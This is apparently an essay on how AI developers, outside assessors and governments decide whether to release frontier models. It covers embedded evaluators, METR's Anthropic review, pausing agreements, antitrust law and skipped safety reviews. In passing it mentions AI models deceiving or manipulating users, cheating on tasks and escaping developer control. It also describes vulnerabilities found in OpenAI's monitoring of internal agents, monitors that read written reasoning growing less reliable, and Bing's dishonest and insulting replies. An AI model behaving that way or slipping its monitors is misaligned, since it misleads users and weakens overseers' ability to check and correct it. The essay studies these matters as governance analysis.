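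| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

The assessors can see much more than an ordinary customer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one model used only inside the company, models' unedited written reasoning, safety case documents and records of past tests. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

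Critics focused on how little contact the assessors would have with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. If the New York Times account is right, the engineers who discussed sycophancy on Slack before the GPT-4o launch had the kind of knowledge she means.

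OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. The company has good reasons to restrict outsiders' access to private messages, which may contain trade secrets and personal matters. It could address some of the criticism by letting assessors search messages about a particular test or incident.

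A rule called attestation limits what Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, an engineer might tell an assessor that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it by other means, such as system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but asking OpenAI to confirm a claim could reveal who made it.

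Companies can also ask for time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, under the principles described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

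Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn nothing from Transluce about the models that most worried staff in November. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will have evidence that doesn't come from OpenAI's leadership, which could make its power to halt a release more useful.

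Assessors also need to stay independent of a company that may want to employ or buy them. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's pilot resembles contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That may make Goodfire better at helping to fix models than at judging whether OpenAI should release them.

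Earlier work suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses quickly. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes. An assessor whose contract ends with its report may never learn whether the company acted on its findings.

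### METR at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This affects safety reviews because faster research leaves less time between models. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR no fee but supplied free use of its models.

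METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, an estimate that took more judgement than the rate of improvement, which was based on test scores.

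Outsiders can't check much of that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up research could help a less careful rival, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially.

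METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR. METR also disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

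METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figure would have been unusually useful to outsiders, because a company's use of its resources can show how it settles conflicts between speed and safety more reliably than its policies do.

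METR used the same access to examine the risk report Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been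 more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

METR had criticised an earlier report, from February 2026, more severely. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests, because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so a reviewer could still improve what the public read without having a veto.

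On 10 November, five days after METR published its two assessments, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work may have influenced the timing, but the announcement doesn't establish that it did. METR had no power to hold back a model in either case.

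### Whether governments should approve releases

A government could instead require developers to get its approval before releasing a powerful model. The main argument is that a company that bears only part of the possible harm may release a model that an authority counting everyone's losses would delay. The authority also would not depend on the company for its position, as OpenAI's advisory group does, or for access, as an invited assessor does.

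The best-known example comes from drug regulation. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's explicit approval before selling a drug.

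The comparison with drug approval has limits. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers update AI models often, and each update might need another review. Drug trials are also more reliable than any existing test for whether a model will deceive its users or escape its developer's control. An authority that relied on the developer's own tests would miss the same problems those tests miss.

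Opponents worry most about delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic. A larger government team could work faster, but it would have more questions to answer. During the delay, people would go without a useful tool, and foreign developers might release theirs. Trump gave a similar reason for dropping even a voluntary review in May.

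Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. A review that cost $10 million in staff time and testing would take up 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% at one that earns $50 million. Large developers may therefore favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Altman has called for a federal framework built on safety cases, and he could be motivated by concern about the risks, commercial advantage or both. Voluntary reviews may have some of this effect too. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, expected them to steer large customers towards suppliers with mature governance.

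A law could reduce this problem by covering only models that reach a dangerous level of capability, whatever the company's size. Most small developers would then never need a review. But someone would have to test models to find out whether they had reached that level, and those tests cost money too.

Political control is harder to prevent. A government that can block a model could hold it back until the developer changed the model's answers about the president, or could approve a friendly company's model sooner. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order affects only what the government buys, but an approval law would give the government similar influence over the models everyone else uses. Written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder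 to hide.

As with reviewers inside companies, much would depend on what happened when the authority missed its deadline. If silence counted as approval, as it did when Kelsey received the thalidomide application, an agency with too few staff would let dangerous models through. If silence blocked the release, officials could delay a company indefinitely without having to give a reason that a court could examine. Requiring officials to name the missing evidence, as suggested earlier for vetoes inside companies, would limit such delays.

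A law that covered only public release would also leave developers in control of the earlier stages. Companies could respond by keeping their most capable models for internal use. They would still benefit from faster research, and METR thinks serious harm could begin during internal use. To prevent this, an approval system would have to cover internal use too, and officials would have to inspect systems that companies now show to only a few invited outsiders.

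## How rivals' speed changes a developer's own decision

No American law makes every developer wait at the same time, so a company that delays a release has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic address this problem in their safety frameworks, and in 2026 people at both companies proposed ways to slow down together.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on three conditions:

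- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Read strictly, the first condition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only when a rival has almost none, although OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attacker makes one attempt on OpenAI's model and one on a rival's. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the rival's stop 80%, independently, so about 21% of attackers get help from at least one model. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 81%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but about 35% of attackers would get help, which is a meaningful increase. If the rival stopped only 5% of attempts, the same change would raise the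 share of attackers who get help from about 95% to 96%.

A rival's release can affect an OpenAI launch even if OpenAI does not invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that decision. The group could therefore pass a model partly because a rival had released a similar one, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard. OpenAI could also change or drop the clause when it rewrites the framework.

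Anthropic's policy has changed more. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause that, according to GovAI, had covered release as well as development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever its rivals do, but it will not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It has made commitments aimed at following them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

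The two companies' clauses have opposite effects when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI cannot confirm that the rival has been careless, so it has to keep its stricter standard. Anthropic is free to keep to its own plans because it cannot be confident that the rival has been careful.

### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Another argument, based on honesty, is that if a company would break a promise under pressure, the public is better off knowing the conditions beforehand.

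The objection is that one careless release could then loosen the rules at every other company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. OpenAI promises to remain safer than the careless developer, but it could keep that promise by being only slightly safer and still be unsafe.

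Companies also judge one another poorly because they see little of each other's testing. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each developer may believe it is more careful than the rest and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops and careless rivals continue, has not yet arisen.

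Events in 2026 suggest that companies have more room to act alone than this argument implies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say whether it would keep to a decision to stop if competitors continued. OpenAI did keep to its pause in August, although Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

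Both pauses were limited sacrifices. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and a pause in general release need not slow Anthropic's training or its employees' use of new models. Neither case shows that a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

### Two companies deciding whether to wait

In the earlier illustration, a two-week delay cost a company $40 million and reduced the expected harm by $100 million. Suppose two similar companies each have a model ready, and each would pay for all the harm its own model caused. If both delay, each is $60 million better off than if both ship. But a company that delays while its rival ships also loses $80 million of business, which leaves it $20 million worse off than if both ship (100 − 40 − 80), so a company that expects its rival to ship will ship too.

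The table shows one company's result compared with its result when both companies ship. The letter g stands for what a company gains by shipping while its rival waits.

| | Rival delays | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +$60 million | −$20 million |
| Company ships | +g | 0 |

If the company that ships picks up all $80 million of the business its rival loses, g is $80 million. Each company then does better by shipping than by delaying, whatever its rival does. Both ship and gain nothing, although each would have been $60 million better off if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever g is more than $60 million.

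If half of that business goes to other companies or disappears, g is only $40 million. Both companies would now do best if both delayed, but neither wants to be the only one waiting. This is a problem of mutual assurance. If p is the chance that the rival delays, delaying is worth 60p − 20(1 − p), or 80p − 20, and shipping is worth 40p. Delaying is worth more when p is above one half.

In a problem of mutual assurance, reliable information may be enough. An evaluator inside each company could confirm that the other is waiting, and neither would have a reason to cheat. The same information would not make a prisoner's dilemma any easier, because a company that knows its rival is waiting can gain $80 million by shipping. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, or $40 million if only half of all violations are detected.

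Two companies that deal with each other repeatedly can have reason to keep an agreement even without a penalty. Suppose that once either company breaks it, both ship early in every later round. The company that breaks it earns an extra $20 million once but loses $60 million in each later round. If δ is the chance that each round leads to another, keeping the agreement is more profitable when 60δ/(1 − δ) is more than 20, which means δ must be above 25%. A company might estimate a lower δ if it thought that winning this round would settle the race, for example because its model could quickly build a much better successor.

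Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view, that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's own statement fits mutual assurance better. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. However, a company that intended to ship anyway could say the same, because nobody can yet test the offer.

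The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will wait. If a company will wait only when all five of its rivals do, and each rival is 85% likely to wait, the chance that all five will is about 44%.

A reputation for safety could reduce what a company loses by waiting. If the company lost less than $60 million of business by waiting alone, instead of $80 million, it would delay whatever its rival did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls competition over safety a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies often become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful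 models, and that this pushes its rivals to do the same.

The companies would have no reason to agree to delay if they bore too little of the harm. At the 10% share used earlier, each would lose $30 million by delaying, even if its rival also waited.

### Proposals for slowing down together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, Felstead writes, but no developer paused.

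The Pacing the Frontier letter, which came from inside the AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to a delay. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

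In September, state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further, calling on developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) did not propose a limit or a penalty.

The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. In November he added principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. He also called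 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the company's conditional offer in June. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 2027.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between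 two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects powerful new capabilities to appear as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, while current ways of checking models' behaviour become less reliable. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He left it to the industry to agree on the first limit.

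There may not be long to agree on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one.

| Proposal | What it commits anyone to | How outsiders could check |
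|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nothing; it asks the government for help | There is no promise to check |
| State legislators' statement | Nothing; it asks developers to negotiate | Third parties would verify the result |
| Amodei's September plan | Anthropic must admit embedded evaluators | Evaluators can report what access they get |
| Pachocki's common limits | Nothing until developers adopt a limit | Comparable measurements of loss, plus evidence that the milestone has been reached |

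### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the loss trend of Anthropic's own models and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Publishing past results gives rivals useful information but does not restrict what Anthropic trains next.

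Loss reflects only pretraining. A developer could stop pretraining just before crossing a limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking without changing its reported loss. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect that improvement.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. The second appears to be far past a limit of 0.68, although it is no better at predicting the text. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also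 have to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, which it is unlikely to share with rivals. An outside assessor could keep a private text and test every company's models on it.

A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to state but might miss important models. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer training operations than the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

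Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead check how a company divides its computing power. Each company would log its jobs, recording, for example, who ran them, on which chips and for what purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, pacing reduces the share of computing power used for research to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and more than half then goes to serving customers. A company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%, still far below 66%.

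In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three measures that the company wanted embedded evaluators to monitor: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is allocated. Yet Anthropic dropped METR's check of its computing power that autumn. Rivals would have little reason to trust a joint limit if a company could cancel the most important check.

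### Antitrust law

An agreement with penalties for shipping early would closely resemble a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the deal without hearing its justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such a deal.

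A company that pauses by its own decision faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. If each company separately hired the same auditor, and a failed test triggered pauses at all of them, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a formal agreement to pause, but one company's failure would still delay another's product. A formal agreement carries the most risk because the features that would make it effective, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also help prove that it existed. Information sharing, which may be enough for mutual assurance, is therefore easier to defend than the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

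Safety may not be an acceptable defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the deal. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

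On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will need to show that an agreement existed, since rivals can reach the same opinion separately. The Pacing the Frontier letter is weak evidence of such an agreement because it asks the government to act and sets no limit on any company's products.

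The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of this work, since OpenAI could pause its own training, publish its loss figures and admit outside assessors without any rival's agreement. But companies would take on much more legal risk if they negotiated the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed two months later.

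*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies do have a commercial reason to want one. If every developer delays, customers have no better model to switch to and keep paying for older ones. Each company would then recover part of the $40 million that a delay costs it, whether or not anyone used the two weeks for testing.

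In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

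A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. It could also penalize developers that continued, providing the penalty needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An American law would leave developers in China free to continue, which is why Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on technology exports.

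## What goes wrong when disputes are settled informally

Pressure from rivals often reaches safety staff in conversation, as when a launch manager mentions a competitor's date or an executive says that a check isn't needed this time. If nobody writes the decision down, outsiders hear of it only when someone leaks it, resigns or testifies in court. The best-documented cases therefore come from journalists and a trial, and much of the evidence comes from people who lost the dispute.

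### Reviews skipped on someone's word

Microsoft and OpenAI share a Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. A New York Times story of June 2024, carried by the NZ Herald, reported that some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused to sign OpenAI's leaving agreement, said he had heard that Microsoft began the test without the joint board's approval. The board found out about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing.

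Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In June 2024 it denied Kokotajlo's claim, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. It then corrected itself and told the New York Times that small tests in India had included an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards. A dated approval form would have quickly shown which model Microsoft had tested and who had agreed to it.

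The test was small and may have been reasonable, and the board might have approved it if Microsoft had asked first. But some users in India seem to have encountered the chatbot's bad behaviour months before its public launch (Fortune, 2023). If the board had known about the test, it could have asked for reports of this behaviour before deciding on a wider release.

Sam Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Business Today (2025) reports that, in Hagey's account, the directors lost trust in Altman partly because of perceived deception of this kind, before they dismissed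 him in November 2023.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, caught the next disputed exemption in time. She testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

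Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than she did, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati's testimony contradicts him if both were talking about the same model. Asked to assume that Molo's version was true, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side had hired, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

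OpenAI rejected Musk's allegations in general (Fortune, 2026), and *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that it won the case in May 2026. The lawsuit concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. She testified under oath, but she also runs a competing AI company. Altman may have lied or misunderstood something a lawyer said.

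A company can avoid relying on a false claim that a launch needs no review by refusing to recognise any exemption until the person with the power to grant it has signed it. The person who wants the launch then cannot be the only source for the claim.

### A risk assessment rewritten on its way up

Google launched its chatbot Bard on 21 March 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT and the new Bing. The New York Times reported the next month that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

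Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, and that they had approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

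Much of this is compatible, since Gennai could have both lengthened the list of risks and removed the recommendation. But without a recommendation, executives are likely to read a list of risks as things to manage after launch. If the sources are right, the leaders who made the decision may not have known that the two people who had examined Bard most closely wanted to stop the launch.

A manager also has to be able to correct her staff. The reviewers may have misread the evidence or applied a standard meant for finished products. Gennai could still have left their text unchanged and added her own argument for the launch underneath, so that the leaders had both opinions.

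Other Google employees shared the reviewers' doubts. Bloomberg reported that one called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal discussions, and another wrote that its scuba diving advice "would likely result in serious injury or death". Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Bard later made many factual errors in public, but no known disaster followed. That doesn't show Gennai was right, because a product can be too risky to release and still cause no disaster.

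### Exceptions that become routine

When an exception passes without trouble, people find the next one easier to grant. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

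Engineers first found damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints after its second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage. Engineers and their managers studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin, and cleared the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what the shuttle had already survived instead of with the original design. From July 1985, a formal restriction should have held back launches until NASA dealt with the problem, but a manager waived it for every flight. The night before the Challenger accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice.

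Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts as normal what its own standards once treated as a warning. The group can end up taking a large risk without anyone deciding to, because each step is small and seems justified by the last success.

A run of exceptions without a serious failure is poor evidence that skipping a check is safe. Suppose each exception carries an independent 2% chance of a serious failure. A team that makes ten exceptions has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no serious failure, and its members may then decide that the check was unnecessary. Over 20 exceptions, the chance of at least one serious failure is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

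The same figures show how little the team should learn. Suppose its members start out thinking an exception is equally likely to carry a 2% risk or a 0.1% risk, then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

| Exceptions in a row without a failure | Chance of such a run if the risk is 2% | How likely the team should now think the 2% view is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 45% |
| 20 | 67% | 41% |
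| 50 | 36% | 28% |
| 115 | 10% | 10% |

Ten exceptions without an incident should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The team would need about 115 before it could reasonably give the higher risk estimate a 10% chance of being right, and an AI developer releases few major models in a year.

The calculation also assumes that every exception carries the same risk. If the risk starts at 2% and grows by one percentage point each time because people become bolder, the chance of at least one failure in ten exceptions is about 49% instead of 18%.

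Google's preparations for Bard show how an exception can become a regular procedure. In January 2023, the New York Times described a company presentation on a "Green Lane" to speed new AI products through fairness and ethics checks. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Two months later, Gennai argued that Bard was an experiment, which took away the reviewers' say over whether to launch it. In May, Google opened Bard to people in more than 180 countries and still described it as an experiment.

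A faster route can be sensible if it is limited to low-risk products, and Google may have had good reasons for using it. An outsider would need to know how many products took the faster route each quarter, and how many should have qualified, to tell whether exceptions were becoming routine. Google has not published either figure.

### Responsibility spread until no one holds it

When the new Bing launched publicly in February 2023, Microsoft owned the product but OpenAI had built the model, so each company could blame the other for problems. According to Business Today (2023), The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing because it would be hard to limit wrong or bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead. Users soon received insulting, dishonest and sulky replies from the chatbot, and Microsoft restricted its conversations.

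OpenAI could say it had warned Microsoft, and Microsoft could say, as it did at the time, that it was still testing the product and collecting feedback. The joint board existed to settle such questions, but little is public about what its members thought of the warning. ChatGPT competed with Bing, which also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to urge caution, so Microsoft may have discounted the warning.

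Directors can also have too little contact with a product to oversee it properly. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and then contacting the board. By his account, the board had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get round its restrictions. This is only one tester's account, and directors can't try everything. But a board that relies on executives to describe a model can't easily notice when they leave something out.

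Sharing a task can make people do it less carefully. Suppose each of three reviewers skims the evidence, assuming that the other two are reading closely, and misses 70% of unsafe models. Even if their mistakes are independent, 34% of unsafe models (0.7³) will get past all three, slightly more than the 30% that one careful reviewer missed in the earlier example.

The usual remedy is to make one named person accountable for the decision, while others keep the right to object. That person must also have enough power to refuse, because otherwise naming them only settles who will be blamed.

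### Staff who stop objecting

An employee who raises a safety objection uses up time and goodwill and may damage her career. If the company repeatedly overrules objections without giving reasons, she may reasonably stop raising them. Executives then hear fewer objections and may believe the models have become safer.

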